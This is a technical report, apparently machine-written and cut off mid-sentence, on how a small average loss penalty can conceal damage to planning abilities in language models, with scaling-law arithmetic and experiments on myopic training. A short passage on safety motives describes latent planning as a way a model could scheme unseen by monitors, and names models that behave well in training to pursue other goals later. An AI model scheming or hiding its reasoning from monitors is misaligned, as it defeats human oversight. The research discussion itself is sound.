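# How a small average loss penalty can hide the loss of planning abilities in language models

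## What average loss measures and what a constraint on training can cost

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary coming next. Training adjusts the network's weights to give high probabilities to the actual next tokens in a very large body of text. Developers track progress by the average loss per token, and they can decide whether to keep a change to the training method or the network's design based on a small difference in that average. Most text takes little foresight to predict, so a change could in principle damage a model's ability to plan several steps ahead while barely affecting the average loss. Whether this happens in practice is disputed, and the answer matters for proposals to make models safer or cheaper by restricting what they can compute in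 advance.

### Loss, nats and perplexity

The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, a token with probability one half costs 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand token costs 6.9. The mean of these costs over $T$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

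The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* uses "So long and thanks for all" as its running example, and the model there gives "all" a probability of 0.44. The table uses that figure, along with invented probabilities for the earlier tokens.

| Token to predict | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| long | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| thanks | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| for | 0.80 | 0.22 |
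| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The total is 7.73 nats and the average is 1.55. Perplexity is the exponential of the average, here about 4.7, so the model was as uncertain per token as if it were choosing among 4.7 equally likely options. A rise of 0.01 nats in average loss raises perplexity by about 1 per cent. Both measures depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so *Large Language Models* recommends comparing perplexities only between models that use the same tokenizer.

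Average loss gives every token the same weight, so the "for" after "thanks" counts as much as a token that the rest of a document depends on.

### Abilities that need a look ahead

Some tokens are planning-dependent, meaning that a model can predict them well only if it has worked out something about what comes later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. A model that has not worked out the noun will do best to write "a", the more common article in English, which is often right but is wrong here. In another of their items, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb must be "is" because the answer will be 1.

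A token is not planning-dependent just because the model has information about future text when predicting it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin internally when it reaches "Texas", but it can predict "is" well without that representation. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use the term latent planning only when an internal representation of the later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

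A planning-dependent ability is one that requires working out something about later steps before producing earlier ones. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a novel that opens with a conflict, moves to a backstory, and ends with a resolution that draws on the backstory. The writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. This may require planning many chapters ahead, whereas choosing "an" in "an accountant" requires looking only one word ahead, so a model that gets its articles right may still write aimless stories.

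### Teacher forcing

During training, a language model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. The model takes its own output as input only later, when it is used to generate text.

Written directions show why the difference matters for planning. Suppose five roads without turnings leave a roundabout, and one leads to the station. The directions name the right exit and then the villages along the road. A traveller has to look ahead to pick the exit, for instance by tracing the road back from the station, but can find each next village from the last one with a glance at the map. Under teacher forcing, the model always has the correct exit in its context when it predicts the villages, so nearly all the tokens are easy even for a model that cannot choose the exit.

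Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut makes the average score look better than it should, and it also limits what the model learns. Once the model can predict the later tokens with the shortcut, those tokens no longer provide any training signal about the plan as a whole, and the model must learn the hard opening choice from the opening token alone. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes what happens when the model is used without the true opening. The model then has to make the choice it never learned to make, and a wrong choice can lead to further errors.

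Next-token prediction does not rule out planning. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce whatever planning went into the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, but doubt whether teacher forcing always produces an accurate predictor. They distinguish this doubt from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, for example, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 86 per cent of the time. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair such errors, but it could not extract a plan from a model that never learned to form one. They conjecture that their argument extends from path-finding to stories, but found this hard to test directly.

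### Pricing a design change

A developer who is considering a change to a model wants to know what it does to the loss and whether the effect will persist in a larger model. The usual instrument is a scaling law, a fitted formula for loss as a function of model size, data or compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted what became the standard form:

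$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The parameter term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the data term is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the original constants fitted it badly. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed exponents worsened the fit. Their estimates are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

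We can use these constants to work out how much a small penalty matters. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 nats for it, of which 1.82 is irreducible, 0.08 comes from the parameter term and 0.08 from the data term. No amount of training could therefore remove about 92 per cent of this loss, although the exact share depends on $E$, whose standard error is 0.03. If a constraint adds 0.01 nats, that is only half a per cent of the total but about 6 per cent of the part that size and data can reduce. On the same constants, an unconstrained model could have reached the constrained model's loss with about 29 per cent less compute.

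Developers routinely make this conversion. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) define a compute multiplier as the compute a standard transformer needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the altered design needs. A multiplier of 1.25 means that the standard model needs a quarter more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses nearly the same quantity, called compute-equivalent gain. A harmful constraint has a multiplier below one, and the 0.01-nat penalty in the example corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.71.

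The multiplier can change as models grow. Chen and colleagues found that adding depth to a network during training gave a multiplier of 1.55 at $10^{20}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps developers count to measure compute, and that the advantage grew with scale. The disadvantage from a constraint could grow in the same way, so a small trial could understate its effect on the full run.

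Such estimates also have considerable error. The standard formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could not see a scaling law in small models when they tried only 4 settings of the training hyperparameters, such as learning rate, at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. If one of two models was tuned less carefully, a loss gap of a hundredth of a nat between them may come from the tuning.

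*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes comparison by fitted scaling laws as standard practice in industry and presents a public platform for architecture research that uses it. A proposed design must first improve the trend of loss against compute over five budgets, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, with loss averaged over eleven domains of text. Its proponents then train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens and test it on mathematical reasoning, question answering and long documents. This second stage measures more than loss, but if the ordinary model at that size lacks an ability, the comparison cannot reveal that the new design would destroy it in larger models. In Hanna and Ameisen's article task, for example, models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a".

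### Why developers and researchers constrain models

One motive for constraining training is safety. Developers can monitor the text a model writes, including any reasoning before an answer, but planning that stays in the model's internal activations doesn't appear in that text. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to study such latent planning, because it could let a model scheme without alerting outside monitors. Alignment researchers have also discussed myopia, roughly having no goals beyond the current prediction, as a safeguard against models that behave well in training so they can pursue other goals later.

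In ordinary training, the loss at a late position sends gradients back to the hidden states of earlier positions, so the model learns to do work early that helps with later predictions. Myopic training constrains the model by cutting those gradients. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced their version in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* to measure how much a model gains from preparing for later tokens. Myopic training appeals to people who want transparency because each step of computation would serve the current prediction, leaving less hidden preparation to search for.

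Some planning would survive myopic training. A model that works out "accountant" in order to write "an" would still be rewarded at the token "an". Myopic training removes the incentive to start early on work that only a later token needs. Because a transformer has a fixed amount of computation for each token, the abilities most at risk are those that need more than one position can provide and must spread the work over several.

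The other motive is to reduce computation. In a standard transformer, each token draws on every earlier token through attention, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size. OLMo3 uses the same proportion of sliding-window layers, which draw on only a limited stretch of recent tokens. Neither change is aimed at planning, but both could harm a plan that depends on an exact detail from far back in the text. Wang and colleagues call such hybrids a mainstream choice, so any harm from this constraint already affects widely used models, while myopic training is still experimental.

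This report examines the claim that a constraint of this sort can remove much of a planning-dependent ability while raising average loss very little, because so few tokens depend on that ability. Lourie and colleagues adopt an opposing working assumption from earlier experiments, that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, whatever their architecture. If that assumption holds, a constrained model loses no more ability than an ordinary model trained to the same loss with less compute.

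## The arithmetic: how an average can absorb a large loss on rare tokens

A small average loss penalty can conceal almost any amount of damage to an ability that few tokens depend on. This follows from arithmetic, but only experiments can show whether models with equal loss have equal abilities.

### A penalty as a sum over slices

A slice is a subset of tokens that some stated rule picks out, such as the articles before nouns or the exit number in a set of directions. Suppose the rules put every token of a test text into exactly one slice. If slice $s$ holds a share $f_s$ of the tokens, and a constraint raises the average loss on those tokens by $\Delta_s$, the average loss penalty is

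$$\Delta L = \sum_s f_s\,\Delta_s$$

This only regroups the terms of the average, so it holds exactly when both models are evaluated on the same text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain ability, and the constraint adds 3 nats to the loss on each such token. That divides the probability of the right token by about 20, so a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.045. The average loss rises by 0.0001 × 3 = 0.0003 nats, and perplexity by 0.03 per cent.

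Losing a planning ability may add even less than 3 nats to the loss on each token that depends on it. In the roundabout example, a model that knows there are five exits but can't work out which one leads to the station will give each exit a probability of one fifth. Its loss on the exit token is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, compared with nearly zero for a model that can plan. If such choices make up one token in 10,000, losing the ability completely adds about 0.00016 nats to the average loss.

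### The penalty in compute, and against random noise

A scaling law turns such a number into compute. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens for a European project that builds open language models. They fitted a law for the lowest loss attainable with $C$ operations of compute:

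$$L^{*}(C) = 1.030 + 60.894\,C^{-0.084}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logarithm of compute gives

$$\frac{dL^{*}}{d\ln C} = -0.084\,(L^{*}-1.030)$$

so a small penalty $\Delta L$ is equivalent to losing a fraction of about $\Delta L / [0.084\,(L^{*}-1.030)]$ of the compute. At $3\times10^{21}$ operations, roughly what 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens require, the law gives a loss of 1.99 nats, and 1 per cent of compute is worth about 0.0008 nats. The penalty of 0.0003 nats is therefore equivalent to losing about 0.4 per cent of the compute.

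The same penalty corresponds to more compute in a larger run, where less reducible loss remains. When model size and data grow in the best proportion, the standard formula also makes reducible loss a power law in compute, with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. This exponent is 0.178 with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Chinchilla had about 0.157 nats of reducible loss, so a penalty of 0.0003 nats is equivalent to losing about 1.1 per cent of its compute. That is still a small fraction, but it is about twice the total compute in the previous example.

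These conversions are most reliable close to the runs used to fit the law. From the same set of runs, Ajroldi and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss of 1.42 nats with the standard formula and 1.03 with one in which size and data interact. At a loss of 2.0 nats, a 1 per cent change in compute changes the loss by about 0.0008 nats under both formulas, but their results diverge for much larger models. Lourie and colleagues likewise found that independent sets of small runs gave laws that were similar near the data but had very different irreducible losses.

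The penalty would also be hard for a developer to notice, because two runs of the same design end with slightly different losses when their random seeds set different initial weights and data orders. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, nine times the penalty in the example. With that much noise, a developer would need over 600 runs of each design for a difference of 0.0003 nats to reach two standard errors.

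Other measurements are similar or larger. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports average standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.006 for translation models, depending on the test set. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens varied by 0.008. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compared designs using three seeds each, which it describes as uncommon for models as large as those it tested. For one constraint on the weights, it ruled out improvements larger than 0.0046 at 360 million parameters and 0.0025 at 3.1 billion. Careful comparisons can therefore detect differences of a few thousandths of a nat, which is still about ten times too coarse for the example.

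The noise is a problem only when the loss is averaged over all tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss on 838 million held-out tokens. A set that large would contain about 84,000 tokens from a one-in-10,000 slice, and a rise of 3 nats on those tokens would be unmistakable. Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but their scores are noisy too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed, while perplexity stayed relatively stable. A drop on a benchmark in one run of a constrained model may therefore be due to chance.

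### How much a slice can lose

Suppose that the constraint improves no slice. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, so no single term can exceed the total. For any slice $r$,

$$f_r\,\Delta_r \le \Delta L \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \Delta_r \le \frac{\Delta L}{f_r}$$

The table gives this limit for two penalties.

| Slice's share of tokens | Largest rise in its loss if the penalty is 0.001 nats | Largest rise if the penalty is 0.01 nats |
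|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 |

The limit is useful for common tokens. If the average penalty is only 0.01 nats, the typical probability of the right token has fallen by at most 2 per cent on a slice containing half the tokens. A developer can safely conclude that the constraint has not damaged the model's grammar.

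For rare tokens, the limit rules out almost nothing. A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary of Ajroldi and colleagues would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows predictions almost as bad as uniform guessing. The loss is smaller for a planning choice with few options. Complete inability to choose among five exits adds only 1.61 nats, so an average penalty of 0.01 nats can't rule it out if such choices make up less than about 0.6 per cent of the tokens.

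The limit also fails if other slices improve. Write $G$ for the net gain on all the other slices, each weighted by its share. Then

$$\Delta_r = \frac{\Delta L + G}{f_r}$$

Suppose the loss on a slice with 1 per cent of the tokens rises by 2 nats per token, while the loss on the other 99 per cent falls by about 0.01 nats per token. The slice adds 0.02 nats to the average loss and the other tokens subtract about 0.01, which leaves a penalty of about 0.01. If the other tokens had not improved, the same penalty would have meant a rise of only 1 nat per token on the slice. If they had improved by about 0.02 nats per token, the penalty would have been zero.

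A constraint on planning could plausibly produce such gains. Under myopic training, the hidden states at one position no longer have to help with predictions at later positions, so they might help slightly more with the current one. The average loss could therefore stay the same while the model loses its ability to plan and gets slightly better at predicting ordinary words.

### From single tokens to whole answers

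Average loss measures prediction one token at a time, but a user usually needs a whole answer to be right. Whether a small loss penalty matters for whole answers depends on how it is spread across tokens.

A penalty of 0.001 nats on every token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token answer, which reduces the answer's likelihood by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Someone who can recognise a good answer could make up for that by drawing about three samples for every one they needed before.

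If the whole penalty falls on 0.1 per cent of documents, and all documents are equally long, the corpus average is the same but the loss on each token in the affected documents rises by 1 nat. A token that had a probability of 0.9 now has 0.33. The likelihood of a 1,000-token answer falls by a factor of $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, which is too large a drop for repeated sampling to recover the answer.

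Both factors apply to one exact text. Many wordings can express the same correct answer, so a model could still succeed if the lost probability went to equally good wordings, but it would fail if the probability went to wrong first moves.

Small changes can also become large ones through repetition. If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

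| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If a model's probability of getting each step right falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss on the tokens that decide each step rises by only 0.01 nats, but the chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls by nearly two thirds. If those tokens make up 1 per cent of the text, the average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. A score that requires every step to be right can also make a gradual decline look sudden, which matters in the debate about emergence.

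The formula $p^n$ assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If a model gets every step right on 99 per cent of problems and every step wrong on the rest, its success rate per step is still 0.99, but it completes 99 per cent of 100-step tasks rather than the 37 per cent expected under independence. A model that can correct its mistakes will also do better than $p^n$, while one that makes more mistakes after the first will do worse.

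Planning may fail even when a task has few steps. Suppose that directions from the roundabout run to 20 tokens, and that a model can only guess which of the five exits to take but predicts the rest perfectly once it has seen the right one. Its loss averages 0.08 nats per token over the directions. When it has to write the directions itself, it goes wrong four times in five. On a journey with three such junctions, it would succeed once in 125 attempts.

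### Loss as a sum of separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling on a similar sum. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Their theory treats prediction as a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and makes three main assumptions:

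- A model either has a skill or lacks it.
- Some skills reduce loss more than others, and well-trained models acquire them in that order, so a larger model has all the skills of a smaller one and some more.
- The frequencies with which text calls on the skills follow a power law.

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and having the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$, with the same two values for every skill. Text calls on the $k$-th most common skill with probability

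$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where the zeta function in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law, even though the network learns each skill all at once. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, loss follows the same power law in parameter count.

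In this model, lacking skill $k$ raises the average loss by $(b-a)\,p_k$, which is the slice formula again. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for loss against parameters in the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. With that exponent, about one token in 22,000 would require the 1,000th skill. If lacking that skill raises the loss on each such token by 3 nats, it raises the average loss by only 0.00013 nats.

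The first test of the idea used artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each example had some bits that identified the subtask and 100 data bits. The network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular data bits was odd or even. The most common subtask made up about 35 per cent of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. As the networks got wider or saw more data, their average loss fell along a fairly smooth power law, while loss on individual subtasks dropped suddenly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest. A network that can only guess on the rarest subtask gets half of those examples wrong, but this adds only 0.00004 nats to its average loss.

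The assumption about order matters to the dispute over equal loss. If a constraint shortens the list of skills without changing the order, the constrained model has the same skills as a smaller ordinary model with the same loss, which is what Lourie and colleagues assume. But if the constraint removes a single skill from the middle of the list, the two models have different abilities despite their equal loss. For example, if a model with the first 100,000 skills loses the 1,000th, an ordinary model with the same loss would instead lack about the 150 rarest. The 1,000th skill is needed about 150 times as often as any of those 150.

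A constraint on planning could well be of this second kind, because it blocks a type of computation no matter how often text requires it. We can't tell from the theory, which describes ordinary training and not how a constraint changes the order.

Evidence that real text works this way is mixed. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats contributed most of the average. Loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one skill. Loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens depend on several skills. The study had only one training run per size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

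They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the network's weights in training, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they estimated their method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the theory to derive a joint scaling law for parameters and data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes work by Kangaslahti and others, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured. Their result supports measuring loss separately for different groups of examples, whether or not skills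 are discrete.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete, and they acknowledge that skills may depend on one another. If many other skills build on planning, a constraint that destroyed planning would damage them too. The average loss would then rise by much more than planning's own share of tokens suggests, making it less likely that a small average increase could hide the loss of planning.

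### Coverage: the mean and the tail

Developers often give a model several attempts at a problem. In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and a checker keeps the best. Reinforcement learning after the main training also relies on repeated attempts, because it can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Both methods can find a good answer with a probability of 1 in 100, but not one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

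Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this precise. Let $\pi$ be a reference source of answers, such as the process that produced the training text, and $\hat\pi$ the model. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, let $R$ be the ratio of the probability that $\pi$ gives the answer to the probability that $\hat\pi$ gives it. Draw a prompt at random, and then an answer to it from the reference. The coverage profile is the probability that this ratio is at least $N$:

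$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\,[\,R \ge N\,]$$

It is the share of reference answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a high value is bad, despite the name.

The mean of the logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the amount by which the model's loss on a whole answer exceeds the irreducible loss. The coverage profile is the probability that the same logarithm is at least $\ln N$, so it depends on the upper tail of the logarithm's distribution, whereas average loss depends on the mean.

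Chen and colleagues prove that success under repeated sampling depends on the tail. If the model makes at most half of the reference answers $M$ times too rare, then about $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ attempts bring its success rate to within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the reference's. For $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 921 attempts. They also prove that for any model and any $N$, Best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ on some task, though not on every task.

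In experiments from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that initially gave too little probability to the desired behaviour did not learn it at all when reinforcement learning rewarded only full success.

**What loss guarantees about coverage.** A low mean limits the tail, but only loosely:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln N - 1 + 1/N}$$

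With the unconstrained model as the reference, the earlier penalty of 0.001 nats per token gives a KL of 1 nat per 1,000-token document. The bound then allows the constrained model to make up to 28 per cent of documents at least 100 times too rare. The actual share is zero if the penalty falls evenly, because every document becomes only 2.7 times rarer. If the penalty falls wholly on 0.1 per cent of documents, the share is 0.1 per cent, even when 100 is replaced by an astronomically large $N$.

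Coverage over a whole corpus can therefore look excellent even when one kind of document cannot be recovered. For a user whose task consists entirely of those documents, coverage fails 100 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues assume that the distribution of prompts stays the same when a model is deployed to a task, and note that a mismatch would add a further term. This matters a great deal for planning, because a planning test consists of exactly the prompts that are rare in ordinary text.

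For some pairs of models, the bound is nearly exact. Suppose one answer has a probability of 1 per cent under the reference and the model makes it 1,000 times less likely. The KL is about 0.06 nats for the whole answer, or 0.0006 nats per token for a 100-token answer.

KL adds up across tokens, so the same excess per token gives a larger total for a longer answer. Chen and colleagues combine their results into a rule that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the reference takes roughly $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon)$ attempts. With an excess of 0.001 nats per token and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rule gives about 22,000 attempts for a 1,000-token answer and 485 million for a 2,000-token one. They consider such predictions far too pessimistic in practice. The rule assumes that all the excess loss could be in the tail, which is often not the case.

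They checked this by training small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between the start and the target. In 94 per cent of the graphs only one path was valid, and the models learned these quickly. The other 6 per cent required harder choices that the models failed to learn from the available examples. KL at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, because the hard graphs added more loss as the paths got longer. Coverage did not change with length, because the hard graphs remained the same small share of the data.

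**When lower loss means worse coverage.** A second experiment used graphs with eight layers of four nodes between start and target. In two of the layers, two nodes led onward, so each graph had four valid paths, but the training data used only one of them. In 90 per cent of graphs, where there was a choice, that path went through the odd node in an odd layer and the even node in an even layer. The other 10 per cent followed the opposite rule. Each graph contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to learn during this stage of training.

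KL fell throughout training. Coverage improved at first, then got worse because the model went from treating the two rules about equally to favouring the common one. For large $N$, coverage predicted success within $N$ attempts better than KL did.

As a simplified example, suppose the model knows both rules but not which one applies. If it follows each half the time, its loss on the choice averages 0.69 nats. If it follows the common rule 90 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.33. But its chance of success within five attempts on graphs that need the rare rule also falls, from 97 to 41 per cent.

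*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots. During training, the average success rate could keep rising while the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts fell. The models became more reliable in conditions they could already handle but less likely to succeed in hard ones. Neither study imposed a constraint on planning, so they show only that the average and the tail can move in opposite directions.

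**Why training may protect the tail.** The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is more hopeful. For a model chosen to give the training data the highest possible likelihood, which is what next-token training aims at, they prove a bound of the form

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{fine}}}{\ln N} + \mathcal{C}_{\text{coarse}}$$

Both terms measure how rich the model class is relative to the number of training examples, the first at a fine scale and the second at a coarse one. Neither depends explicitly on the length of the answer, and the first shrinks as $N$ grows. Good coverage can therefore require far fewer examples than low KL.

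When a model makes a training answer $N$ times too rare, its log-likelihood on that answer falls by about $\ln N$ nats. A model that did this to many training answers would have a lower total log-likelihood than the true distribution, so training would not select it. This argument applies to whole answers, and the selected model can still make a few of them impossible.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an event that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a training set of 1,000 examples. The event probably never appears in the training set, in which case the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, but its coverage failure is only 0.0001. That is small enough for most purposes, but it doesn't help someone who cares about that event, because the model will never produce it.

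The theorem also assumes an ideal training procedure. For one simple class of models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of plain gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens as sequences get longer, and that limiting the size of each update removes the problem. They suspect that Adam, a standard training method that also rescales its updates, has a similar benefit, but they have not proved it.

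Nobody can compute the coverage profile exactly for natural text, because the true distribution is unknown. *TailSFT* (2026) therefore uses a practical measure, which is how often a model succeeds within many attempts. Chen and colleagues propose comparing candidate models in pairs. For each model, they count the held-out answers to which a rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability, and they choose the model whose highest count against any rival is lowest. A developer could run the same count on a constrained and an unconstrained model to see whether a penalty is spread evenly across texts or concentrated in a few.

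The theorem also requires that the model be able to represent the true distribution, and a constraint on training or architecture may break this condition. If a constraint makes some plans impossible to represent, all the available models are imperfect, and training may produce one with poor coverage even though a better one is available.

Chen and colleagues construct such a case, which the following numbers illustrate. Every prompt has two good answers, each with a true probability of 0.5. Model A is slightly wrong on nearly all prompts, giving one of the answers a probability of 0.452. Model B is exactly right on 99.9 per cent of prompts, but on the remaining 0.1 per cent it gives one of the good answers a probability of only 0.0005. A's average excess loss is 0.0045 nats and B's is 0.0031, so with enough data training will select B. Model A can produce either answer to any prompt within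 a few attempts, but on 0.1 per cent of prompts B needs about 2,000 attempts on average to produce the less likely answer.

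## Training runs that stop a model from preparing for later tokens

Myopic training removes a model's incentive to prepare for later tokens and changes nothing else, so it is the most direct test of how much that preparation helps. Wu and colleagues compared myopic and standard training on an artificial task, multiplication and ordinary text. On the artificial task, myopic models barely learned a skill that standard models learned well, but their average loss was only slightly higher when the task rarely required that skill. On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss by an easily detectable amount, but the experiments did not test planning.

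### Cutting the gradients

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but the gradient is easier to follow if we imagine that each position has its own copy. Write $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. A change to $\theta_i$ can affect the loss at position $i$ and at later positions, but not at earlier ones. Over $n$ positions, the full gradient is therefore

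$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

In a grid with a row for each $i$ and a column for each $j$, the terms of the first sum lie on the diagonal and those of the second lie above it. The diagonal terms train each position to predict its own next token. The off-diagonal terms train it to leave information that improves later predictions, even if this makes its own prediction somewhat worse. Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms.

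This takes only a small change to attention, the only route between positions. A later position reads an earlier one through keys, which determine how much it attends to that position, and values, which carry the content. Wu and colleagues compute the keys and values for earlier positions from a copy of the hidden states that blocks gradients. The later position can still use everything the earlier one computed, and it still learns how best to read it. But errors at the later position no longer train the earlier one to compute something useful to it.

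Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a properly myopic model under certain conditions. Real networks do not meet all of these conditions. For example, the proof requires the loss to be strongly convex, and so to have a single minimum. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier research had found that a model's hidden states often contain information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something for later tokens that doesn't help predict the next one. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for the next token also help with later ones. For example, a model predicts almost every word of a recipe better if it represents the text as a recipe, so it would learn to do this even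 if training didn't reward preparing for later tokens. Myopic training discourages pre-caching but doesn't affect breadcrumbs.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add circuit sharing as another explanation for features with no immediate use. All positions use the same weights, so a feature that helps predict the next token at some positions may also appear at positions where it doesn't help. Myopic training does not prevent this, so a myopically trained model can still carry information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. This gives a reason to doubt that every computation in such a model serves the current prediction.

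Circuit sharing cannot supply a feature that has no immediate use at any position. Rofin and colleagues tested this with small two-layer transformers. Each sequence began with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In the easy version, the model then had to output the most common token so far. In the hard version, it had to output the token that had most often followed one particular token, A. The natural solution takes two steps of attention. The first marks each position where the previous token was A, and the second, at a later position, counts the tokens at the marked positions. The marks do not help predict the next random token.

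On the easy version, which needs one step of attention, both ordinary and myopic models gave the right first answer every time. On the hard version, which needs two steps, ordinary models were right 99 per cent of the time and myopic models 76 per cent.

### The myopia gap and its two parts

To define the myopia gap, Wu and colleagues first define a myopic model. Its weights $\tilde\theta$ must satisfy

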